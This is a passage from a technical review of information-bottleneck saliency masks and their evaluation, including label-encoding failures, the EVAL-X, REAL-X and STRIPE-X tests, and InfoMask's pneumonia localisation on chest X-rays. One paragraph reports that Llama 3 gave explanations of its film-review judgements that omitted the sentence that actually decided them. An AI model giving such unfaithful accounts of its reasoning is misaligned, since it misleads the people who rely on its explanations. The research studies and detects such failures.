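Zhmoginov and colleagues deliberately produced this failure with images that contained a digit from 0 to 4 and four solid rectangles, which they call anchors. The anchors were unrelated to the label but easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct. A mask can show or hide each anchor, which gives 16 patterns, more than enough to encode five digits. The trained classifier was about 99% accurate even though the masks often left out the digit altogether, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

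The researchers then opened extra rectangular patches at random places in the finished masks. Accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits, even though uncovering more of an image removes no evidence. A classifier that relied on the digits should have stayed fairly accurate.

Part of this fall occurred because the classifier had not been trained on such patches. After fine-tuning on masks with random patches, its accuracy on the worst digit, 2, was 70.3%. This recovery is hard to interpret because the classifier may have learned either to recognise the code despite the patches or to use parts of the digit that the patches happened to uncover.

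### House numbers and the size of the mask

The masks also encoded the label in the house-number experiment when the target for the autoencoder loss was lower than the one that gave good masks. They often had alternating transparent and opaque lines, which reduced the autoencoder loss and still let the classifier count the digits. At even lower targets, the masks covered the digits and left other parts of the picture visible.

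These masks were almost entirely transparent for one-digit numbers and mostly opaque for four-digit numbers. Predictions from mask size alone were right 59% of the time. The classifier, which also received the masked image, did only 3 percentage points better, so nearly all of its accuracy could have come from mask size.

The classifier may still have used the picture. A mask that covers the digits traces the outline of the number, and a longer number leaves less background visible. Zhmoginov and colleagues note that if all digits had the same proportions, showing the background around them would be reasonable, because its shape would reveal how many digits there are. But a person looking for the evidence would still find the digits hidden and the wall marked as salient.

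### Limiting the mask network's view

One remedy is to give the mask network a small receptive field. Each part of the mask then depends only on the nearby part of the image, so a digit in one corner cannot cause the network to reveal an anchor in another. Zhmoginov and colleagues recommend a receptive field about as large as the feature that distinguishes the classes.

Their experiments with planted rectangles offer some support. The mask network's receptive field covered about 40% of the image size on MNIST and nearly the whole image on CIFAR10. The researchers suspect that this is why the masks fitted the rectangles better on MNIST and why mask size revealed more about the label on CIFAR10. However, the images, the networks and the targets for the autoencoder loss also differed, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the receptive field caused these results.

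The remedy also requires knowing the size of the relevant feature in advance, which is often part of what the saliency map is supposed to reveal. A receptive field large enough to recognise a digit also lets the network encode the label, because it can identify the digit and then unmask a blank pixel next to it.

### Opening random patches during training

Random patches can be part of training as well as a test. The mask network produces a mask M, and the training procedure adds a transparent rectangle at a random position to make a larger mask M′. The penalty applies to the image under M, but the classifier receives the image under M′:

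β I(X; X ⊙ M) − I(X ⊙ M′; Y).

If the label depends on which anchors are visible, uncovering a random patch can reveal the wrong anchor and corrupt the code, but it cannot corrupt a visible digit in the same way.

On the anchor images, masks trained like this mainly covered the digits and seemed to highlight their distinctive parts. Accuracy stayed above 93% for every digit, even with random patches. On the house numbers, newly trained masks nearly always concentrated on the digits. Random patches barely changed the results in the experiments with planted rectangles and with several digits.

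A code can still be optimal with random patches. In the 5-bit example, let the mask show two blank pixels in opposite corners for class 1 and nothing for class 0. The two pixels always appear together, so they still reveal only 1 bit about the image. A patch too small to reach both corners leaves at least one of them visible for class 1, so the classifier can recover the label every time, and the score is again β − 1. The objective therefore still allows a code of this kind, although the good results on anchors and house numbers show that the networks did not find one.

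Using random patches as a check has the same weakness. The code with two corners can meet all three criteria that Zhmoginov and colleagues suggest for cases where the correct region isn't known in advance. These criteria are that the classifier is nearly as accurate as a separate one trained on whole images, the autoencoder loss falls in the chosen range, and predictions change little when random patches open.

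### Conditioning on the mask

Another approach is to give no credit for anything that the mask alone reveals about the label. Zhmoginov and colleagues do this by conditioning both terms of the objective on M:

β I(X;Z|M) − I(Z;Y|M).

In the 5-bit example, anyone who knows the mask already knows the label, and the blank pixel adds nothing. Both terms are zero, so the code scores 0. If the object always appears in the same place, a fixed mask that shows it scores 5β − 1, which is better than the code's score when β is below 0.2.

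The training procedure is much more complicated. It needs a classifier and three autoencoders: one for the visible pixels given the mask, one for the mask, and one for the whole image given the mask and the label. The third autoencoder already receives the label, so a mask that only encodes the label does not help it reconstruct the image. The loss therefore favours masks that contain other information about the image.

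On the anchor images, the new masks covered the digit region, were nearly independent of the label, and allowed 94% accuracy. With several digits per image, they were almost indistinguishable from the earlier ones. But the method failed on the planted rectangles, the easiest task for the original objective. There, the masks were transparent around the edge of the image and almost opaque in the centre. The centre's opacity depended on whether the image had a rectangle, so the classifier could reach nearly 100% accuracy by averaging the visible pixels.

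The obvious mask for this task shows the rectangle when there is one and hides the whole image otherwise. Such a mask reveals the label by itself, so the conditional objective doesn't reward it. To satisfy the objective, the network would have to leave a similar area visible in images without a rectangle, so that the area's shape and position revealed nothing about the label. Instead, it learned a mask that was almost independent of the label but still conveyed enough to predict it. The researchers consider the objective sound in principle but doubt that their third autoencoder can model realistic photographs accurately enough for it to work.

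### Training the classifier on random masks

A code works only if the classifier has learned what the mask network's choices mean. If both networks train together, the classifier can learn that a visible pixel in the top left corner stands for a 3, and the mask network can then show that pixel to signal a 3. Jethani and colleagues prevent this by training the classifier on masks whose visible pixels are chosen by coin toss, independently of the image. The position of a visible pixel then carries no information about the label, so the classifier can learn only from the pixel values. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns the true probability of each label given any set of visible pixels.

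They use such a classifier in two ways. EVAL-X is a test for masks that another method has produced. It predicts the label from the masked images, and a large drop in accuracy suggests that the original classifier relied on a code. REAL-X builds the same idea into training. Its classifier learns only from random masks, while its mask network learns to maximise

log q(y | visible pixels) − λ × number of visible pixels,

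where q is the classifier's probability for the correct label and λ sets the penalty. The classifier never adapts to the mask network's choices.

On MNIST, the researchers chose the sparsest masks that kept each method's accuracy within 5% of the whole-image classifier's. INVASE is another existing joint-training method. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure and penalty but trains the classifier on the mask network's choices.

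| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X is the most informative, because they differ mainly in how they train the classifier. BASE-X often showed few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, so the lack of pixels itself encoded the label. INVASE may have scored badly for another reason, since it tended to select the same pixels for every digit.

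The exact EVAL-X scores may be somewhat unreliable because EVAL-X has to extrapolate when L2X shows it only one pixel. In its training images, each of the 784 pixels has a 50% chance of being visible, which leaves about 392 visible and practically never fewer than 300. L2X's score of 11.4% is close to guessing, which is plausible for one pixel, but a score in the middle of the range could partly reflect EVAL-X's own errors. Jethani and colleagues report that EVAL-X's evaluations were similar to those of separate models trained for each set of features.

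They also tested the methods on X-rays, about half labelled normal and half labelled as showing an enlarged heart, using 16 × 16 pixel squares as the features. L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X and BASE-X from 74.3% to 51.7%, both close to guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible squares were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The ranking shows that REAL-X's masks made sense to doctors, but not that they showed what the classifier used.

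### A formal definition of encoding

EVAL-X can reveal a code, but it does not define one. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply a definition by separating a masked image into the positions the mask chose, v, and the values visible there, a. A mask is encoding if, for some set of masked images that occurs with positive probability,

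P(y | the values at v are a, and the mask chose v) ≠ P(y | the values at v are a).

In the 5-bit example, a blank pixel gives class 1 a probability of ½. Once we know the mask selected this pixel, the probability is 1, so the mask is encoding. A mask that always shows the same region is never encoding, because its selection cannot depend on anything. A mask that moves at random is not encoding either, because its position is unrelated to the label.

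By this definition, Zhmoginov and colleagues' masks for the planted rectangles encode the label in about half the images, even though they look exactly right. When a rectangle is visible, it settles the label, and the mask's choice of region adds nothing. But the masks were closed for most images without a rectangle. With no pixels visible, the probability of a rectangle should stay at ½, yet the closed mask makes it nearly certain that there is none. Opening a decoy hole, as the conditional objective would require, does not help. A hole with no rectangle in it proves little by itself, but it becomes conclusive if the hole would have been placed over any rectangle in the image. To prove from the visible pixels alone that there is no rectangle, a mask has to show nearly the whole image.

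Puli and colleagues also describe a less obvious kind of encoding, in which the mask shows real evidence but hides the reason for selecting it. They built images from four patches, with colours on the left and two animals on the right. If the colour was blue, the upper animal determined the label, "cat" or "dog", and if it was red, the lower one did. A mask that shows only the deciding animal is encoding, because the animal's position reveals the hidden colour.

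They used these images to compare EVAL-X with two other tests. ROAR trains a classifier on what is left after the chosen patches have gone, and a higher loss counts as better. STRIPE-X, their own test, starts with the EVAL-X score, which is the average log probability of the correct label, and subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the label in the mask's choice, given the visible values).

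They set α to 20. Guessing between two equally common classes gives an EVAL-X score of −0.69, so a STRIPE-X score below that is a sign of encoding. Higher is better in every column.

| Visible patches | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and deciding animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Deciding animal only | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
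| Patch that best supports the prediction | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Patch whose position gives the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

The last three masks are encoding. ROAR gives two of them its top score, because the remaining patches are useless without the deciding animal. EVAL-X ranks the full explanation first, and Puli and colleagues prove that a mask with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. But that guarantee helps little when the mask is too small to show all the evidence. EVAL-X then scores two of the encoding masks above the harmless one that always shows the lower animal. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding masks below the other two. However, it needs an extra model to estimate the penalty, and errors in that model can wrongly penalize a harmless mask.

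REAL-X failed this test. Limited to one patch, it chose the deciding animal and hid the colour in every image. This seems to contradict an earlier result from Jethani and colleagues, who used artificial data in which one feature determined which others mattered. REAL-X selected this feature every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. The difference is that REAL-X could select as many features as were worth the penalty in that experiment. A strict limit on the visible area can bring encoding back even when the classifier has never adapted to the mask.

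Encoding can also occur without a mask network trained for the purpose. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge artificial film reviews and select all the words it had based its judgement on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. In over 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that described the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective that was. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) have since extended this work by evaluating whether free-text explanations are sufficient.

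### What a frozen classifier rules out

A post-hoc bottleneck leaves the classifier's weights fixed, so the classifier cannot learn to associate a blank corner with a label. This rules out codes that the two networks would have to develop together, such as L2X's single pixels and the patterns of anchors. A mask that shows only a blank corner can encode "dog" only if the classifier already tends to predict "dog" from that corner.

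However, the classifier may already have such tendencies, because one trained only on whole images can give arbitrary answers to mostly black ones. Puli and colleagues give an example with four inputs, in which the label depends only on the middle two and the outer two are noise. Suppose a faulty classifier always predicts class 1 when only the first input is visible and class 0 when only the last one is. A mask can then get a perfect score by showing only the first input when the middle two indicate class 1, and only the last when they indicate class 0. The classifier's existing errors let the mask encode the label without the classifier adapting to it. Training on random masks reduces such errors, but it also changes the classifier, so it doesn't help explain one already in use.

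A mask can also hide the evidence that determined what it shows, even when the classifier is frozen and perfectly accurate. Suppose a, b and c are fair bits, and the label matches a 90% of the time if c is 1 and matches b 90% of the time if c is 0. A classifier that receives only a correctly assigns 70% probability to the label that matches a, and the same holds for b. Showing a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 therefore gives an average log probability of −0.44, while showing c gives −0.69. A mask that can show only one bit does best by using c to choose between a and b, which leaves c hidden.

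Finally, a mask can select parts of the input that support an answer the classifier reached for other reasons. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this deliberately with film reviews. They took the classifier's prediction for the full review and chose words by their statistical association with that label, without consulting the classifier again. These explanations passed the EVAL-X test at every length from 10 to 100 tokens (words or word pieces). The chosen words predicted the label, but the procedure for choosing them used no information about how the classifier had reached its prediction.

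## InfoMask and the localisation of pneumonia in chest X-rays

Zhmoginov and colleagues' masks cover pixels and need an autoencoder to estimate how much information remains. *InfoMask* (Asgari Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues, 2019) puts the bottleneck inside the network, on a single-channel feature map, where the short Gaussian formula for the variational bound can replace the autoencoder. The researchers used this method to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pneumonia can appear as an opacity, a patch of lung that looks whiter than the area around it. They trained the network only on labels for whole images, then compared its masks with boxes that radiologists had drawn.

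### From X-ray to mask

An encoder with six convolutional and two pooling layers turns the X-ray into a feature map. One more layer reduces this to a single number per position, which the researchers call the attention map, and the network enlarges it to the size of the X-ray. From the attention map, further layers compute a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every position. The network then draws

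z = μ + σε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and computes the mask

M = min(1, max(0, sigmoid(z) − τ)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The threshold τ lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.5, M is zero wherever z is below zero, and elsewhere it rises with z towards 0.5. The classification layers receive this masked map instead of the X-ray. The loss is again the cross-entropy plus a weighted KL term, with α as the weight in place of β. The distribution q is a standard Gaussian at every position.

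The KL term limits how much z can reveal about the X-ray, which differs from limiting how much of the mask is open. A position with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and adds nothing to the penalty, but at τ = 0.5 it opens half the time. The network could keep it closed 98% of the time by setting μ to −2, or open 98% of the time by setting μ to 2, and either change adds 2 nats. At τ = 0.9, pure noise opens a position only 1.4% of the time, so keeping it closed adds almost nothing to the penalty, while keeping it open adds a lot. The size of the mask therefore depends on both α and τ, and the paper reports neither value.

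The threshold sets mask values below τ to exactly zero. At τ = 0.5, positions with z = −3 and z = −1 both become zero, so the classification layers receive the same value from both. The penalty applies to z before thresholding, so it also counts information that the threshold removes. Above the threshold, mask values remain graded and can convey how strong the evidence is as well as where it is.

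### The X-rays and their labels

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues say their images came from ChestX-ray8, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health. They used 20,547 images for training, 2,568 for validation and 2,569 for testing. The task was to tell X-rays showing pneumonia from normal ones.

These numbers add up to 25,684, the same number of patients that *Deep Learning for Automatic Pneumonia Detection* (Gabruseva, 2020) gives for the training data of a contest the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran in 2018. The contest used part of the same collection, with new labels and boxes from radiologists, so InfoMask's images and boxes probably came from the contest.

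If so, the classes were unbalanced. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* lists 20,672 controls and 6,012 pneumonia images in the full RSNA set, so a classifier that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right 77% of the time, compared with 82% for InfoMask. The AUC is more informative. It is the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it, and guessing gives 0.5.

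### Small masks that miss most of the box

The usual measure of localisation is intersection over union, which divides the overlap between two boxes by the total area they cover. InfoMask's masks can consist of scattered pieces, which are hard to summarise in one box. The researchers therefore measured the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the radiologists' box. A mask with a single pixel inside the box would score perfectly, so they also reported the false positive rate, which measures highlighting outside the box, and the false negative rate, which measures how much of the box the mask missed.

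The InfoMask paper compares its method with Grad-CAM, applied both to a baseline network of similar design and to CheXNet, an existing pneumonia classifier with about ten times as many parameters. The comparison also includes two other versions of InfoMask, one without the KL term and one that replaces it with an L1 penalty on the size of the mask's values.

| Method | Highlighted area inside box | False positive rate | False negative rate | AUC |
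|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the baseline | 0.12 | 0.196 | 0.20 | 0.8333 |
| Grad-CAM on CheXNet | 0.34 | 0.077 | 0.71 | 0.8644 |
| InfoMask without KL | 0.19 | 0.095 | 0.81 | 0.8375 |
| InfoMask with L1 instead of KL | 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.8306 |
| InfoMask | 0.44 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.8251 |

The L1 row roughly shows the score that chance would produce. Its masks covered about 1% of the box and 1% of the rest of the image, so they were no more likely to fall inside the box than outside it. Of their area, 11% fell inside, which should be close to the share of the image that the boxes occupy. InfoMask's 44% is about four times that.

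If the boxes fill a tenth of each image, InfoMask highlights about 4% of the image and Grad-CAM on CheXNet about 10%. A little under half of InfoMask's highlighted area is inside the box, so it covers a fifth of the box, compared with 29% for Grad-CAM. InfoMask's masks are therefore small and fairly precise. They could direct a doctor to a suspicious spot, but they would show far less than the pneumonia's full extent.

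The false negative rate of 0.20 for baseline Grad-CAM is doubtful. It contradicts the researchers' description of how the scores were distributed over the test images, which ranks InfoMask second on false negatives, behind only Grad-CAM on CheXNet. If the figure is correct, it suggests that the baseline produces a very different kind of map, one that covers most of the box and a lot of healthy tissue.

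The other columns also fit poorly. If the boxes fill a tenth of the image, a map that covers 80% of the box and 19.6% of the rest would have about 31% of its area inside the box, but the table gives 12%. If the map covered only 20% of the box, the share would be about 10%. This calculation treats averages over many images as if they described one image, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the true rate was closer to 0.80. In that case, baseline Grad-CAM localised pneumonia no better than chance.

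InfoMask also had the lowest AUC of the five. Its AUC was only slightly below the baseline's (0.8251 against 0.8333), which may be acceptable in exchange for a mask, but it was further below CheXNet's. The comparison with CheXNet also can't separate the effects of two differences, because Grad-CAM on CheXNet explains another classifier and has a much coarser grid. On a 224 × 224 image, the last feature map of a network like CheXNet has 7 × 7 positions, each covering 2% of the image, so its highlights easily extend past the edge of a box.

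### Removing or replacing the KL term

Without the KL term, the masks covered about the same share of the box as InfoMask's (19% against 20%) but nearly four times as much of the area outside it. The KL term therefore made the masks more precise by removing background, without finding more of the pneumonia. Since the encoder and the threshold function stayed the same, this comparison is the study's best evidence that the information penalty itself improves localisation. The KL term also lowered the AUC from 0.8375 to 0.8251.

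The L1 penalty nearly emptied the masks. It penalises a useful position as much as a useless one with the same value, so it plausibly works less well than a penalty on information. But its effect depends on its weight, and a lower weight might have left larger and better masks. The researchers report only one result for it, so the experiment doesn't show that L1 penalties fail in general.

The L1 version's AUC of 0.8306 is harder to explain. It almost equalled the baseline's, although the masks covered about 1% of the image and were no more likely to fall on the opacity than elsewhere. If the classification layers received only those positions, most of the information that separated the classes came from something other than visible opacities. The source could have been label encoding, since the encoder and classifier train together and nothing in the loss prevents it, or a difference in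 how the hospital took the X-rays. Or the researchers may have scored the masks at a stricter threshold than the one used in training, in which case the classifier received more than the scored masks show.

### Using boxes to choose the threshold and the epoch

The abstract describes localisation "without using any pixel-level or bounding-box annotations", which is true of the gradients that trained the weights. But the researchers needed boxes on the validation images to choose the thresholds and the training epoch. They chose each method's threshold to minimise localisation error on those images. To choose the epoch, they took the checkpoints with the highest classification accuracy and kept the one that localised best.

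The test images were separate, so the reported scores should still be a fair estimate for similar X-rays. But a hospital with no boxes could not make the same choices, and its results might be worse. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) shows how much the threshold alone can matter. For class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, changing the threshold moved the share of correctly localised findings between 35% and 59%, with the same network and maps. It is more accurate to say that InfoMask learns without boxes but needs some for tuning.

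### What a closed position still reveals

Masking out a position in InfoMask does not hide the pixels beneath it, because neighbouring positions already contain information from those pixels. The same is true of the feature masks that Aniraj and colleagues tested.

The layers in the encoder determine how far this leakage reaches. A 3 × 3 convolution widens the receptive field by twice the current spacing between positions. A 2 × 2 pooling layer widens it by that spacing once and then doubles the spacing. Starting from single pixels, the receptive field grows through InfoMask's eight layers as follows:

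3, 5, 6, 10, 14, 16, 24, 32.

Each position in the encoder's output can thus respond to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, and neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart. Enlarging the attention map and computing μ and σ can only widen the square. Pixels near the centre of the square usually influence the position more because more paths through the network connect them to it, so 32 pixels is the encoder's maximum reach and information typically travels less far.

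With a spacing of 4, each pixel away from the image's edge lies in the receptive fields of 8 × 8 = 64 positions, and the mask hides it completely only if all 64 are closed. An open position marks a 4 × 4 square on the saliency map but can carry information from a 32 × 32 square, which has 64 times the area. On an X-ray 224 pixels wide, 32 pixels is a seventh of the width, so the receptive field of a position that appears to lie in the lung can include the edge of the heart.

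The false negative rate of 0.80 does not show that the classifier ignored four-fifths of the opacity. Part of the blank area inside the box lies close to open positions in the mask, and information from that area may have reached the classifier through them. The mask may also appear to filter out background outside the box that still influences the prediction.

The limited receptive field rules out some label encoding, because an opacity in one lung cannot make the mask reveal a position over the other. In deeper networks, each feature position depends on far more of the image, so masking the features hides less of it.

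### How radiologists drew the boxes

The boxes are uncertain. *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how 18 radiologists made the RSNA set. For every suspicious opacity, a radiologist drew the smallest rectangle that contained all of it. Opacities are rarely rectangular, so even a perfect outline leaves part of the box blank. An ellipse that touches all four sides covers 79% of its rectangle, which would give a false negative rate of 0.21, far too low to explain InfoMask's 0.80.

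The readers had no clinical information, side views or earlier X-rays. Doctors normally confirm pneumonia from the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory tests, so a box marks an opacity that could be pneumonia. Most images had a single reader. Of the 4,527 images with three readers, 1,380 (30%) needed another radiologist to decide, because the readers disagreed on the category or one had marked an area that neither of the others had.

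Combining the boxes also made them smaller, because where several readers had marked the same opacity, Shih and colleagues kept only the area where the boxes overlapped. The average box covered 51,063 pixels in the contest's test set, compared with 77,663 in the training set. A mask that exactly filled the larger box would have about a third of its area outside the smaller one, even if both boxes marked the same opacity.

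Qiu found a similar difference in CheXlocalize, a separate collection in which two groups of radiologists outlined the same findings. Although both groups had the same instructions, the typical outline from one group had 68% as much area as the other group's. A difference of a few percentage points between two saliency methods can therefore depend on whose boxes the researchers use.

### What agreement with a box can prove

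Findings from later evaluations of Grad-CAM and related maps on chest X-rays also bear on InfoMask's results. One is that a method can score well by always highlighting a common site of disease, regardless of what the individual image shows, because the lungs appear in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray.

Qiu tested for this by moving each predicted box, without changing its size, to other positions, including the centre of the image. These moved boxes served as controls. One measure was the share of the predicted box inside the radiologist's box, with at least 10% counting as correct, which is essentially InfoMask's measure applied to boxes instead of masks. On pneumonia, neither class activation mapping nor Grad-CAM did better than the best control by this measure. With intersection over union, Grad-CAM scored above its control on pneumonia, but class activation mapping still did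 not. The test is difficult but possible to pass, since radiologists beat the equivalent controls on four to seven types of finding in CheXlocalize, depending on how Qiu set up the comparison.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues did not use this kind of control. Their 44% is four times what a randomly placed mask would get, but a mask that always highlighted the most common site of pneumonia would also do better than a random one. We therefore don't know how much of the 44% depends on the individual X-ray.

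Box size also affects the comparison because, as Qiu points out, dividing by the predicted area rewards smaller boxes even if their position is no better. By the estimate above, InfoMask highlighted less than half as much of the image as Grad-CAM on CheXNet. Raising CheXNet's threshold until both methods highlighted the same area could remove part of InfoMask's lead of 44% against 34%. In one of Qiu's comparisons, adjusting the thresholds to give boxes of similar size turned a clear 5.6-point deficit into a 1.3-point lead that was not statistically significant.

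Improving a map's localisation can make it less faithful to the classifier. Qiu's method, PACE, multiplies a class activation map by a second map from a network that never received disease labels. The second map marks places that look unusual compared with the same place in other X-rays, so it helps to find disease using information that the classifier never had. At the usual threshold, PACE localised 64% of findings correctly, compared with 53% for class activation mapping and 57% for Grad-CAM. But its correlation with an occlusion map of the classifier was only 0.15, compared with 0.22 for class activation mapping and 0.20 for Grad-CAM. This lower faithfulness was consistent across three networks. PACE's lead in localisation is not robust, since Qiu designed the method using the same boxes that were used to test it, and it does worse than both other methods under different rules for turning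 a map into a box.

InfoMask's mask is more closely connected to its classifier than PACE's map is, because the classification layers receive only what the mask lets through. But the box scores measure only localisation, so they cannot confirm this.

A well-placed map also does not mean that the diagnosis is correct. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on the NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the better network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

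The researchers then tested whether misplaced maps could reveal wrong diagnoses. They measured how concentrated each map was on the chest, a looser criterion than agreement with a box. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false, and the maps for these were usually as concentrated on the chest as the maps for correct ones, probably because a confident false positive comes from something in the chest that resembles disease. Adding the map's score to measures of the network's confidence never improved the AUC for error detection by more than 0.011.

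At the Hanoi hospitals, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose maps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it to 50.3%. On the NIH images, selecting by map in the same way raised the rate slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

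## Masks inside the feature maps of natural-image classifiers

Classifiers for ordinary photographs are much deeper than InfoMask's encoder, so more of the background can leak through a mask on their features. Three designs published between 2021 and 2025 build masks into such classifiers during training. One penalises the information in a vector computed after the mask, another penalises the mask's area, and the third gives a second network only the selected parts of the picture.

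### An attention map with the penalty behind it

*Information Bottleneck Approach to Spatial Attention Learning* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds an attention module to two standard convolutional networks, VGG and a wide residual network. The first part of the network turns the image into a feature map. For each position in the map, the module predicts the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, draws a score from it, and multiplies every channel at that position by the score. The grid of scores is the saliency map. The remaining layers turn the weighted features into the mean and standard deviation of a short random vector, and the network predicts the label from a sample of that vector.

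Let X be the picture, A the attention map, Z the vector and Y the label. The objective is

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X,A).

Cross-entropy stands in for the label term, as in Alemi and colleagues' bottleneck, and the same kind of variational bound, with a standard Gaussian r(z), stands in for the other:

I(Z;X,A) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x,a) ‖ r(z))],

where E averages over pictures and over the attention maps drawn for them. The loss is therefore cross-entropy plus β times this bound, with β = 0.01. (The paper's printed loss formulas have the wrong sign on the KL term, which would reward information instead of penalising it.)

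The penalty covers A as well as X because A is random. By the chain rule,

I(Z;X,A) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;A|X),

and the second part is what Z reveals about the noise in the attention map. That noise contains nothing about the picture. Zhmoginov and colleagues subtract the randomness of their mask for this reason, while Lai and colleagues leave it in the penalty. This makes the calculation easier, because Z is a simple Gaussian once both the picture and the attention map are known. Without the attention map, its distribution is an average over every map the module might have drawn. The result is still an upper bound on I(X;Z), only a looser one.

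The penalty applies to Z, several layers after the attention map. If the map is open everywhere and the later layers discard the background features, Z and the penalty can be exactly the same as if the map had blocked the background. The objective therefore doesn't force the map to close. A bright region shows where the module let features through, but the later layers may have discarded them.

Dim regions are just as hard to interpret. Each position has one score that multiplies all its channels, so any nonzero score, however noisy, preserves the ratios between channels. Later layers can still use these ratios to recognise a pattern.

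### Rounding the scores

To restrict the map further, Lai and colleagues round each score to the nearest of a small set of anchor values, 20 for VGG and 50 for the wide residual network. The anchors start evenly spaced between 0 and 1 and move during training. If two neighbouring anchors are 0.50 and 0.75 and the module produces a score of 0.60, the network uses 0.50. One extra term in the loss then pulls that anchor up towards 0.60, and a weaker one pulls the module's score down towards 0.50. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training uses the straight-through method.

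With 20 anchors, a score can take 20 values, so it holds at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. This limit doesn't apply to the features the score multiplies, so rounding blocks a position completely only if the score rounds to zero.

### Lower error and steadier maps

The attention module improved accuracy. The table gives error rates on two sets of small photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100, and on CUB-200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species.

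| VGG version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.77% | 30.62% | 34.64% |
| Bottleneck, no attention map | 4.64% | 22.88% | 23.94% |
| Bottleneck with attention map | 4.28% | 21.56% | 23.73% |
| Same, with rounded scores | 4.10% | 20.87% | 21.83% |

Most of the improvement over plain VGG also appears without an attention map. On CIFAR-10, the bottleneck alone accounts for 3.13 of the 3.67 percentage points. Some of this may come from the training procedure, because the plain VGG figures are from earlier papers, while Lai and colleagues trained the other versions themselves. The last three rows allow a fairer comparison, in which the attention map and rounding together removed 0.5 to 2.1 points.

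To test interpretability, the researchers changed pictures and checked whether the attention maps stayed similar. They pasted in a coloured block or a house-number picture, or removed some spatial frequencies. The score was the percentage of pictures with similar attention maps before and after the change, counting only pictures whose predicted label stayed the same. With an 8 × 8 block on a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 picture, the new module on VGG scored 99.7% and an earlier attention method scored 79.6%. With a 16 × 16 block, the scores fell to 20.6% and 7.1%.

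These scores measure stability, not faithfulness. A map that was identical for every picture would score 100%. If the block covers the part of the animal that the classifier was using, a faithful map should move to whatever evidence the classifier used instead, so a stable map can be wrong. The score can also fall when accuracy improves. On the wide residual network, rounding reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 3.60% to 3.43% but lowered the score with 8 × 8 coloured blocks from 93.9% to 84.2%.

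### AIM and its top-down masks

In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) use binary masks and drop the information penalty. They want a classifier to rely on the object instead of its usual background, without needing the object marked in the training images.

The main network, ConvNeXt-tiny, produces feature maps of 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 positions. It runs as usual, without masking, and then a second pathway works back from the coarsest map. A small mask network uses Gumbel-softmax to choose which of the 7 × 7 positions to keep, and the rest are set to zero. The pathway enlarges the masked map and adds it to the 14 × 14 map, which has its own mask. It can stop there or continue to 28 × 28. The classifier receives the final sum. Each level also has its own classification loss, so each mask has to keep enough information to predict the label by itself.

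The masked maps are added together, so a position in the final map is blank only if every mask is closed there. Two masks that are each 25% open can therefore leave up to half the picture open, and three can leave up to three-quarters.

The masks also act on features that the network has already computed from the whole picture, so an unmasked position over a bird may still contain information about the water around it. Alshami and colleagues describe the relationship between mask and prediction as "what you see causes what you get", which is true of the feature positions but not of the pixels beneath them.

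### Limiting area and limiting bits

On datasets with misleading backgrounds, training adds a penalty for each mask,

6 × (r − τ)²,

where r is the share of positions that are open and τ is a target, usually 0.25 or 0.35. The target starts at 1, with the masks fully open, and falls gradually so that the classifier has time to adapt.

The penalty grows whether the mask is open more or less than τ. At τ = 0.25, a mask that is 5% open and one that is 45% open both add 0.24 to the loss. Even if the useful evidence covers only 5% of the picture, opening the mask elsewhere, up to 25% in total, lowers the penalty. An information penalty is lower whenever less information passes, so it doesn't reward opening a useless region.

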